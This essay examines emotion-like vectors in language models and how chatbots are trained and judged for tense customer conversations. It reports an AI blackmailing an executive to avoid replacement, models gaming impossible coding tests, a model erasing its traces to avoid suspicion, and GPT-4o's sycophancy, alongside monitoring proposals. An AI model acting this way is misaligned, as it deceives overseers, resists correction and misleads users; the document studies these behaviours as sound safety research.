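Anthropic tested whether its emotion vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. It ran them over a large collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages that clearly involved the corresponding emotion. A stricter test kept the wording the same and changed only a number. In the prompts, a user reports having taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

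The researchers also looked for the directions in which the 171 vectors differ most from each other, without using any information about what the words mean. An emotion's position along the main direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant it is, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its position along the next direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity, which is higher for "furious" than for "gloomy."

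These figures are impressive but limited in scope. The ratings come from a 1977 study of 300 people and include only 45 of the 171 words. The two directions account for about 27 and 14 percent of the variation among the vectors, leaving more than half unexplained. Pleasantness and intensity also miss distinctions that matter for social norms. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, gives the example of anger at a slight to oneself and indignation at a broken norm, which can be equally unpleasant and intense.

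The vectors also predicted the model's preferences. Anthropic offered it pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers amplified one of these vectors while the model read about an activity, the model chose that activity more often.

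### Blackmail with seven minutes left

Amplifying a vector in this way is called steering. If *h* is the model's activity at some point in the text and *v* is an emotion vector, the researchers replace *h* with:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* × *v*

A positive *c* amplifies the emotion and a negative *c* suppresses it. The prompt stays the same, so any consistent change in behavior comes from the vector.

In the best-known test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading the executive's pleading emails, since the model uses the same vectors for other people's emotions. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and spiked when the model wrote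 that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail. The activity returned to normal when Alex went back to ordinary emails.

Without steering, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely does so. Steering the snapshot toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it toward "calm" lowered it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report rates of 72 percent with "desperate" amplified and "calm" suppressed, and 0 percent with steering in the opposite direction. Suppressing "calm" produced some extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

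Not every unpleasant emotion made blackmail more likely. Suppressing "nervous" increased blackmail, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate. A moderate amount of "angry" also increased it, but with a large amount the model acted as people in a rage do and told the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Reducing every negative emotion would therefore remove some of the model's restraint along with its desperation.

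### Cheating in a calm voice

In another set of tests, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no correct program could meet. After several failures, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property. It used that property to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on lists without it. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

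Steering the model toward "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering it toward "calm" made cheating less common. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they amplified "desperate," it cheated just as much, but its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion.

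Suppose an electricity company tells a chatbot to resolve every complaint within five minutes, and the chatbot can't find a payment that an angry customer says he made. It could mark the complaint as resolved anyway. A supervisor who read the transcript for signs of strain might find a polite, orderly conversation. Hochschild's distinction between surface acting and deep acting applies oddly here, because the chatbot appears calm although nobody has told it to act calm.

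### An emotion, or a situation without options

Most stories about desperate people are about people running out of options, so the "desperate" vector might represent the situation rather than the emotion. Peiris (2026) argues for this reading in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* On this view, steering toward "desperate" is like telling the model that it has no good options left, and the model continues as people in such situations often do.

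Anthropic's design partly separates emotion from topic, because it pairs each topic with all 171 emotions. For example, the character whose flight is delayed is desperate in some stories and serene in others. But a writer who has to make that character desperate will probably add a dying relative at the destination, so the situation changes along with the emotion.

Peiris's evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. In tests where that model could take destructive actions, vectors for pleasant emotions made those actions more common, while vectors for unpleasant emotions made them less common and led the model to deliberate more. The vector for "perfectionist," a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as the one for "paranoia." Peiris suggests that both put the model into a situation that calls for care. That inference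 is reasonable, but a paranoid person and a perfectionist might also both check their work for different reasons.

Other parts of Peiris's case are weaker. In one episode, the model attempted an impossible proof. "Desperate" rose as it tried, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds these pleasant emotions hard to explain because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, the cheating should have looked desperate. But people can cheat out of desperation without showing it, as when an embezzler keeps tidy accounts.

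Peiris proposes a test that Anthropic could run on episodes it has already studied. In two of them, Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it wrote code that erased its own traces, and in the other, it widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analyzed these episodes with a method that breaks the model's activity into many small patterns without starting from a list of emotions, and found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those patterns were active, emotions would not account for something important in the behavior. A different test would use new stories in which some characters have no options but are at peace, and others have many options but are desperate. Steering the model with vectors from each set would show whether the lack of options or the desperation produces the cheating.

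### Concepts of emotions

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude represents emotions but doubt that it has them, even in a functional sense. They set consciousness aside and focus on what emotions do. Emotions help people interpret situations. They also change how people process everything else. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion vectors only change what it is likely to write next, as any other feature of the context would. They conclude that the researchers found concepts of emotions, like the concept of fear that a novelist can use without being afraid.

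They add that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain. Studies that pool hundreds of brain scans have failed to find a distinct region for each emotion, and fear in one person or situation can look quite different from fear in another. So they think a single, consistent "afraid" vector is more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion. This part of the argument is less convincing, because averaging 1,200 stories yields a single vector however much the stories differ. The method therefore provides little evidence about whether each instance of fear looks the same inside the model.

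Goldenberg and Gross's main argument is a testable claim about how models work. They say that they would be persuaded by changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. Some published results already come close. Amplifying anger changed the type of response from a calculated threat to a public exposure, and unpleasant emotions made Mythos Preview deliberate longer before acting. A language model also has a mechanism called attention that determines which earlier words influence the next one. Its settings depend on the model's activity, so steering could narrow attention. Goldenberg and Gross say no such narrowing occurs but cite no measurement of it.

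They have a stronger case when they argue that these emotions don't persist as human moods do. Anthropic itself describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood. When the "desperate" vector builds up over several failures, those failures are all still in the transcript, and the model can respond to them afresh at each step. A clerk can be short with a customer because of an argument at breakfast, but a model carries nothing like that into a conversation unless somebody puts it in the text or the training.

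Evidence on motivation is starting to accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes training models in a maze with no emotional content and extracting a vector for the punished paths. That vector aligned with negative emotion concepts and made words about failure and impossibility more likely, even in unrelated tasks. The paper argues that the training used an estimate the model already had of how well it was doing relative to its goals. *AI Wellbeing* reports that models try to end bad experiences when they get the chance. Both findings suggest that models have learned more than the meanings of emotion words, though a model could also have learned from text that people leave unpleasant situations.

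The steering experiments show that the vectors influence behavior and don't merely accompany it. They can't show that the model feels anything, and they don't distinguish an emotion from a concept that the model applies to the character it is playing. That last distinction may matter little for predicting how a chatbot will treat an angry customer, because a chatbot that is only playing an impatient character still treats the customer impatiently.

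### The same structure in other models

Other researchers have since found similar vectors in models whose weights anyone can download. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues tested two small models in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), and Hollowell tested Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. The table shows how well the main directions matched human ratings.

| Model | Pleasantness | Intensity |
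|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and only nine stories per emotion, and they reported the best figures from any layer. Still, Claude clearly isn't the only model that represents pleasantness, and the presence of this representation in a model without post-training supports Anthropic's view that these representations come from pretraining.

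The evidence on intensity is weaker. In both small models, the correlation never rose above 0.21 when Apertus wrote the stories, and it roughly doubled when Gemma wrote them. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 matches Anthropic's, but it depended on using all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27, the typical correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count this result as a replication.

Hollowell also measured the stored representations of individual words, before the network processed them. Pleasantness already correlated at 0.48, but intensity only at 0.18. Much of the emotional structure is therefore in the vocabulary itself, as Goldenberg and Gross would expect, while the model computes intensity from context.

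Neither study tried to change behavior, and the studies that did offer modest evidence. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the expected effect in all nine models it tested, but it measured how active the target emotion became, which is close to what steering changes directly. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues removed the emotion directions from two small Qwen models and had them judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when the researchers removed random directions that disturbed the models by the same amount. This comparison matters because almost any large disturbance makes a model worse at its task. On movie reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

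Another possible explanation is that steering works by making certain words more likely. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Sun and colleagues changed how often three open models refused requests by steering the models' emotional intensity. They suggest that the words models use to refuse are low in intensity and unpleasant, so steering in that direction makes those words more likely. This could explain a change in refusals, since the first few words often determine whether a model refuses, but it less naturally explains why a model would spend a page working out how to pass a test dishonestly. Repeating the impossible coding tasks on an open model, with random vectors of the same size for comparison, would help test this explanation.

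### Emotion without character

Zare grants that language models have functional emotions but argues that this doesn't amount to character. Zare draws on Aristotle's distinction between a person who acts well against their inclinations and one whose feelings and judgment agree. Both might treat an angry customer the same way on an ordinary day, but they would behave differently on a bad day or when nobody is watching.

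According to Zare, a machine with emotional character would need something at stake for itself, as in Damasio and Man's proposal. It would also need a continuous history that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Current chatbots mostly lack all three. A stored note that a customer was once kind to the chatbot isn't gratitude if it works only as extra text in the prompt. Zare cites a 2024 study in which models' expressed values became less stable as conversations grew longer.

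Zare also separates how an agent interprets a situation from how it acts on that interpretation. Two clerks may both follow the principle of being gentle with frightened people, but one sees the man at the counter as frightened and the other sees him as a bully. Similarly, in NormAct, Gemini 3 Pro followed norms far more often once a person had pointed out the relevant facts. Turning up "calm" or "compassionate" wouldn't help a model that had misread the situation.

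Zare would test whether a model has a stable disposition or is only performing by steering it away from its usual state for some time, then stopping and checking whether it recovers in situations that don't repeat the original instructions. The test needs a second model for comparison, one that behaves the same in ordinary evaluations but learned to do so another way, for example by picking up cues that it is being evaluated. If both recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished them. Recovery also wouldn't show that the model's character is good, because a cruel disposition can be as stable as a kind one.

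Zare acknowledges arguing for the three conditions without showing that they are necessary. A company might also prefer a machine that doesn't meet them. A chatbot with no history can't hold the last customer's insults against the next one, and one with nothing at stake has less reason to protect itself at a customer's expense. The company does, however, need the chatbot to keep behaving well under pressure.

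### Watching for desperation

As one remedy, Anthropic proposes tracking the model's vectors for desperation or panic and checking its work more closely when they spike. Desperation can arise in many kinds of task, so this might catch misconduct that nobody had thought to look for, as well as cheating that a reader of the transcript would miss because the model's writing stays calm.

At a service counter, though, desperate customers are normal. The vector also responds to other people's emotions, so a monitor would have to look at the model's own replies, not the customer's messages. Single spikes are unreliable too, because in Hollowell's tests at least 52 percent of the vectors were most active on a token with no emotional meaning of its own.

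A more serious worry is that the monitor would miss calculated misconduct. If Peiris is right, a model that hides its actions may show no unusual emotion. In the Mythos Preview results, pleasant emotions accompanied destructive actions, so a monitor that flagged only distress would have missed them.

### Letting it show

Anthropic also advises against training models to hide emotional expression. Such training may teach a model to mask the underlying representation rather than remove it, and the model may then learn to mask other things. The steering results make this plausible because they show that desperation can lead a model to cheat without showing in its text, but they don't show that training would have this effect.

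This advice conflicts with the feeling rules of most service jobs. Companies don't want a chatbot to tell a man without electricity that it finds him frustrating. In Hochschild's terms, a developer who penalizes every irritated reply is training surface acting. Deep acting would mean changing the state behind the reply. A developer could also let the model report its difficulties somewhere the customer doesn't see, without penalizing it for what it writes there.

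*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma and Gemini models expressed distress in tests, while other families of models didn't. The researchers trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, with no loss of ability. This drop in expressed frustration doesn't by itself show what happened to the state behind it. The researchers say that changing the earlier training would be much better than a repair afterward.

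They also found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models were about equally prone to expressing distress after pretraining. Post-training then made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less so. So even if models inherit their emotions from human writing, how readily they express distress depends heavily on post-training.

### Stories about staying composed

Anthropic's remaining proposal is to change what the model inherits by adding pretraining text that shows resilience under pressure and warmth with appropriate boundaries. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach a month later. Their paper, *Teaching Claude Why*, examines why earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in staged tests and how to stop it.

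Researchers concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and had not prepared models to act on their own. When a model had to do so, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI systems do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

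The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it resisting temptation in similar scenarios, but its misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. (The 22 percent is an average over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and is unrelated to the 22 percent in the emotion study.) When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

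A smaller dataset did at least as well, although it looked nothing like the tests. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. For instance, a user who runs security for a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be able to cut off more customers without human approval. Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

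The researchers also trained models on documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. When they used a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though none of the stories involved blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

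About 12,000 of the stories were about good "mental health." Their characters set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay composed in difficult conversations, and many of the stories are about ordinary conversations with users. The narration uses inner monologue to describe how the character ought to experience the situation. The stories express feeling rules through fiction, and they aim at deep acting because they cover what the character feels as well as how it replies. Adding these stories cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

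The composure may not be what helped. The stories added about 30 million tokens of text, and Kutasov and colleagues found elsewhere that adding more documents about the constitution kept reducing blackmail. They acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked. They also measured misconduct, not emotion vectors, so the reduction doesn't show that the model became less desperate. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on stories about composure and another on the same amount of text about kind characters who never face pressure. They could then give both copies the impossible coding tasks and compare how often each cheats and how strongly the "desperate" vector activates.

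Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in every run of this evaluation, while Opus 4 resorted to it in up to 96 percent of runs. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in general, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, came close to zero on blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The later models weren't trained on scenarios like the test, so their scores are better evidence of their general behavior.

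Kutasov and colleagues point out that none of this would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. A chatbot might have read thousands of stories about patience, but if the company then rewarded it for every complaint it closed within five minutes, it could still learn to politely close the angry man's complaint without finding his payment.

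## Training and judging conduct in tense conversations

To train a chatbot to handle angry customers, a company needs examples of tense conversations and a way to score the chatbot's replies. Recordings of real conversations may include replies that the chatbot shouldn't copy. Scoring replies by how well they calm the customer can also reward the chatbot for lying.

### Police encounters from public video

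In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from real encounters between police officers and the public. They started with about 5,000 videos from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. A language model checked each transcript for 30 features, such as threats, empathetic statements and signs that the video was an advertisement. The researchers kept a video if it had no signs of irrelevant content, at least two signs of police involvement, and at least three signs of either escalation or de-escalation. That left 1,500 encounters, averaging 18 minutes each. They used 1,350 for training and 150 for testing.

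The trained models play the civilian. The goal is to give police trainees a practice partner small enough to run on portable equipment such as a virtual reality headset. At each step of a test encounter, the model gets what the real officer said and writes the civilian's answer.

Before training, small models played suspects unconvincingly. When an officer shouted at it to stop resisting, Qwen 2.5, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered, "Please calm down. I am not resisting." After training, it answered, "Get off me! I didn't do nothing!" Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as a judge, rated Qwen's realism at 35 out of 100 before training and 62 after. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model given a few examples, scored 55. Two human specialists, who didn't know which model wrote each reply, also rated the trained Qwen higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.28 out of 5 versus 3.90, but they looked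 at only 12 scenarios.

For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the recorded civilians behaved well, because trainees need practice with people who don't. But a developer who used the officers' lines to teach a chatbot how to handle angry people could be training it on bad examples, because the filter doesn't require that anyone calmed down. A video of an officer making things steadily worse would pass. Reviewers classified 100 of the selected videos and found successful de-escalation in 12, failed attempts in 10, and escalating conflict in 22. The rest had mild tension or none.

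Even those labels are uncertain. The two reviewers initially chose the same category for 45.5 percent of the videos, and discussed the others with a senior expert. That percentage is impossible with 100 videos but matches 5 out of 11. The paper's other agreement figures, such as 90.9 and 63.6 percent, are also multiples of one eleventh, so the comparison may rest on far fewer than 100 videos.

One of the paper's sample transcripts shows how mixed the officers' conduct is. A woman in handcuffs insists that she is married to a celebrity, while the officers remark on the size of his pool. After 17 minutes of circular conversation, a deputy reads her the charges and patiently explains that he isn't asking whether she is guilty. A model trained on the officers' lines would learn from both the patience and the remarks about the pool. It would also learn from people who can use the threat of arrest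 to calm someone, which a clerk can't do. Somebody would have to label the officers' lines to separate good conduct from bad, and would face the same choices about whose judgment to record as the designers of earlier datasets did.

In a further test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the officer against each model, and the trained Qwen scored best for both realism and de-escalation. Since the same model always played the officer, the de-escalation score mostly reflects how easily the simulated suspect calms down, which doesn't necessarily make the suspect better for practice. Hasan and colleagues say it is still unknown whether training with these models improves officers' decisions.

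### Instructions based on nonviolent communication

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to tell a model how to behave. Nonviolent communication is a way to resolve conflict in which people describe what happened without judging it, acknowledge feelings, identify the needs behind them, and make requests rather than demands. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) turned this method into a page of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. For example, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing blame, and ask about missing details before giving advice.

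In each test conversation, one model played a user upset about something like a family dispute or a disagreement at work, and another played the assistant. After five turns, a third model scored how the user's level of conflict had changed. A score of −2 means the user became hostile or refused to talk, 0 means they kept repeating their grievances, and +2 means they regained their composure or started working on a solution. The table shows average scores over 500 scenarios, first with a standard prompt and then with the special instructions.

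| Assistant | Low-resistance user | Medium-resistance user | High-resistance user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 |

The instructions helped in all nine combinations, but only by 0.08 to 0.22 points. The most resistant users still ended angrier, on average, than they began. With Llama as the assistant, 56.4 percent of conversations with these users escalated, down from 64.4 percent, but most of the conversations that no longer escalated ended in stalemate rather than with the user calming down.

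The researchers varied "resistance" by using a different model to play the user at each level, after noticing that larger models stayed angry longer in that role. Replacing the least resistant model with the most resistant one lowered the score by more than 1.4 points in every case, several times the effect of the instructions. The result therefore depends mostly on which model plays the upset user, and nobody checked which of them behaves most like a real person. The researchers also didn't try a simpler instruction, such as "be kind and patient," which might have worked just as well.

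The simulated users were angry at somebody else, such as a relative or colleague, whereas the electricity company's customer is angry at the organization the chatbot speaks for. This difference matters because the instructions tell the model that its role is not to judge who is right. That is sensible when a user complains about a sister, but if the company has lost the customer's payment, declining to say who was at fault is an evasion, and the customer would probably notice.

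### Soothe first, then solve

A company can also train a model to grade replies and then use its grades as rewards. In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a grader for spoken conversations. The model takes audio of what the user said and of a reply, reasons about the reply and grades it from 1 to 4. To make training data, they had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write conversations with four replies of different quality, and used speech software to read them aloud in specified tones.

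Under the guidelines, a reply to a furious customer must first soothe the customer or take responsibility, and only then offer a solution. A reply that does both in a fitting tone gets a 4, one with generic reassurance or a mechanical voice gets a 3, and one that deals only with the problem gets a 2. The lowest grade is for losing emotional control or putting procedural obstacles in the customer's way.

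In one sample, a customer says the company's system has lost the documents for a bid that opens in an hour. The best reply calls this a critical mistake, asks the customer to calm down and listen, and says technicians are recovering the data and an emergency channel is open. A reply with nearly the same words in a flat voice scores 3. Suggesting that the customer check the recycle bin scores 2, and asking whether the customer deleted the files by mistake scores 1.

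The order makes sense for the man at the counter, who would hear an early request for his receipt as an accusation. But the guidelines for such cases don't mention honesty, so the best reply would get full marks even if the emergency channel didn't exist. That reply also admits fault before anyone has found out what happened. It tells a furious person to calm down, which a skilled clerk avoids. A clerk who said only, "I've just stopped your disconnection," would get a 2 for ignoring the man's feelings, though those words might calm him more than sympathy would.

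The grader's own training rewarded precision. If *d* is the distance between its grade and the correct one, the main reward was:

reward = 2e^(−2*d*) for *d* below 3, and 0 for *d* = 3

An exact match earned 2 points, but a grade that was off by one earned only 0.27, so the grader had little to gain from choosing middle grades to avoid large errors.

EmoS gave the correct grade 83.8 percent of the time on synthetic speech, close to the 86.0 percent average of six graduate students. GPT-4o-Audio scored 52.6 percent. However, the test grades came from the same process as the training grades, so a high score partly reflects how well EmoS learned DeepSeek-R1's standard for a good reply. Its accuracy fell to 62.9 percent on 531 examples of real speech from YouTube that people had graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below that, at 43.3 percent, but the researchers kept only examples on which at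 least three of the four human graders agreed, which removed many of the hard cases.

Wang and colleagues plan to use EmoS to train chatbots. Training a chatbot to score well with this grader would not reward it for checking that the emergency channel exists before announcing it.

### When models play both the customer and the judge

Simulated customers cost little to run, and no real person gets hurt when a reply goes wrong. They are useful for finding replies that fail badly, but they provide much weaker evidence that a reply works.

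A customer simulated by a language model has nothing at stake and never hangs up. It calms down when that is a likely continuation of the conversation. Models are trained on many dialogues in which someone says, "I hear how frustrated you are," and the other person softens. If the model playing the customer and the model judging the result both learned this pattern from text, the experiment may confirm a convention of written dialogue rather than show how angry people react. Adding a second model as a judge helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes about social norms.

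The nonviolent communication score also measures only the user's emotional state, so a reply that calmed a simulated customer with a lie would count as a success. To learn whether a reply works, researchers would have to test it on real people and track what happened to their complaints.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 Americans comfort an AI. Each participant had three short text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer. Between conversations, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach, another watched two videos of less than a minute each, a third got both, and a control group got neither.

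A language model then scored the participants' messages. Participants gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing feelings. The videos raised overall scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26.

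These effects are large for about 20 minutes of participation, but they are averages. Only 21.6 percent of the people with the coach, and 26.3 percent of those who also saw the videos, improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9 percent of the control group.

The coach taught the same six behaviors that the scoring model counted, and both ran on GPT-4o, so participants might have learned only how to score well. To check, the researchers had 150 other people read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by 10 points, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 93 percent of the time, but when they differed by one point, the choices were no better than chance. The coach's average effect was about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say this means an observer would prefer the later conversation about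 two-thirds of the time. The predictions they report from their statistical model imply closer to 58 percent, so the improvement is real but an observer would often miss it.

Participants' answers to questionnaires about how empathetic they are explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their scores. After their conversations, 87 percent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much," but the scoring model rated only 9 percent as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy without knowing how to express it. For example, someone who badly wants to help a friend may start listing job websites.

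That interpretation is plausible, but the study measured only self-reported feelings. Some participants may have felt little for a partner they knew was a chatbot.

If people can feel empathy without expressing it well, a machine can presumably express it well without any corresponding internal state, so a warm reply is poor evidence of a functional emotion. The scoring also suits people who mainly want someone to listen. But a man about to lose his electricity wants somebody to do something, and a clerk who kept encouraging him to say more would soon make him angrier.

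### The same sympathy for everyone

Kumar and colleagues also had four AI models comfort the same simulated people. The models scored well, but their messages were much alike. The researchers measured novelty by finding the most similar message from another conversation about the same trouble and subtracting the similarity from 1. Typical human conversations scored about 0.44, while the AI models' averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.20. The newest of the four, Claude Opus 4.8, dates from 2026, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

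Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because each model repeated every scenario 20 times while the human messages came from hundreds of different people. A single clerk who comforted the same customer 20 times would also repeat herself. But a company that replaces its clerks with a chatbot replaces many people with one model, so its customers would experience this sameness. Skill also seems to reduce variety a little, since the best tenth of human conversations scored between 0.35 and 0.38.

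A stock phrase does little harm the first time. But a customer who hears "I completely understand your frustration" on the fourth call about the same missing payment will take it as a sign that nobody has read the notes from the first three. To fix this, the chatbot has to mention a detail specific to that customer, such as the date they paid, rather than just vary its wording.

Participants who had worked with the AI coach mostly avoided the problem. Some picked up short phrases such as "it sounds like," but their messages stayed about as varied as those of the control group.

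### An update that users liked

A chatbot that learns from customers' approval can learn to please them instead of helping them. OpenAI found this out with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable." A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

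OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a chatbot can tell a customer honestly that his payment is missing, or tell him falsely that it has arrived. The main reward catches only some lies, so it gives the honest reply 0.9 and the false one 0.6. Customers' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the false one 0.9. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If the main reward's weight falls to 40 percent and the individual scores stay the same, the false reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66.

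Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' response over the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to hold back future models over such behavior problems even when the metrics look good.

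That policy is good but hard to keep. Like the clerk who could tell when to ask for the receipt, the testers had a feeling that nobody could put into words. A company with a release date will find it difficult to act on a feeling like that.

### Support and agreement

Researchers use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 50 percent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right.

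A common test called ELEPHANT uses stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists four behaviors the test measures: validating the user's perspective or behavior, softening criticism, accepting a doubtful description of the situation, and taking the user's side whichever side that is.

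Validation is hard to capture in a single score. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) treats it as a component of sycophancy and describes it as affirming users' feelings. Kumar and colleagues gave people points for almost exactly the same behavior, so "Of course you're angry" could count as sycophancy in one study and skilled empathy in the other. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors can't resolve this, because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and misleading in another. Someone first has to decide how much validation is too much.

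The last of ELEPHANT's four measures avoids most of this difficulty by checking whether a chatbot sides with both people in a conflict. Suppose the angry customer tells a chatbot about the rude clerk, and the clerk tells it about the abusive customer in a separate conversation. If the chatbot tells each that they did nothing wrong and the other did, at least one answer is mistaken, and researchers don't need to know which. A company could run this test on the complaints it receives.

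There is no simple ranking of the models of 2026 by sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found that it depends on how people reach a model, for example through a chat page or through the programming interface that researchers generally use. Earlier studies that the paper cites found differences by topic and language, and one found more sycophancy in larger models. A good score on a researcher's English test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when a customer complains in Arabic through the company's app.

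### Users in distress

A chatbot's agreement does the most harm when users can no longer tell what is real. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models built around users' well-being, cites reports of conversations in which people were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who later read the exchanges described how users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for their interpretation. The paper argues that training on approval teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement.

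Users with delusions can't be the judges of the replies they get, because they will probably prefer replies that confirm the delusion. This is the main reason to have clinicians rate these conversations. A clinician can check whether a reply took the person's fear seriously without accepting the belief behind it, and whether it encouraged them to talk to someone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes safety tests on topics such as suicide and health, but its evidence on the model's manner comes from automatic tests, users and the company's own testers, not from clinicians. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

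Clinicians' ratings would have limits too. Several clinicians should rate each conversation without knowing which model wrote the replies, and the company should publish how often they agreed, since even trained reviewers disagreed about whether police encounters had calmed down. Clinicians would also see only the transcript, which doesn't show whether the person slept that night or called a friend. To find out whether its chatbot helps, the company would need to ask some users later, with their consent.

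### Two replies to the man at the counter

Suppose the man with the missing payment is shouting at the company's chatbot instead of a clerk, and has just called the company a bunch of thieves. The chatbot can postpone a disconnection for seven days. Here are two possible replies.

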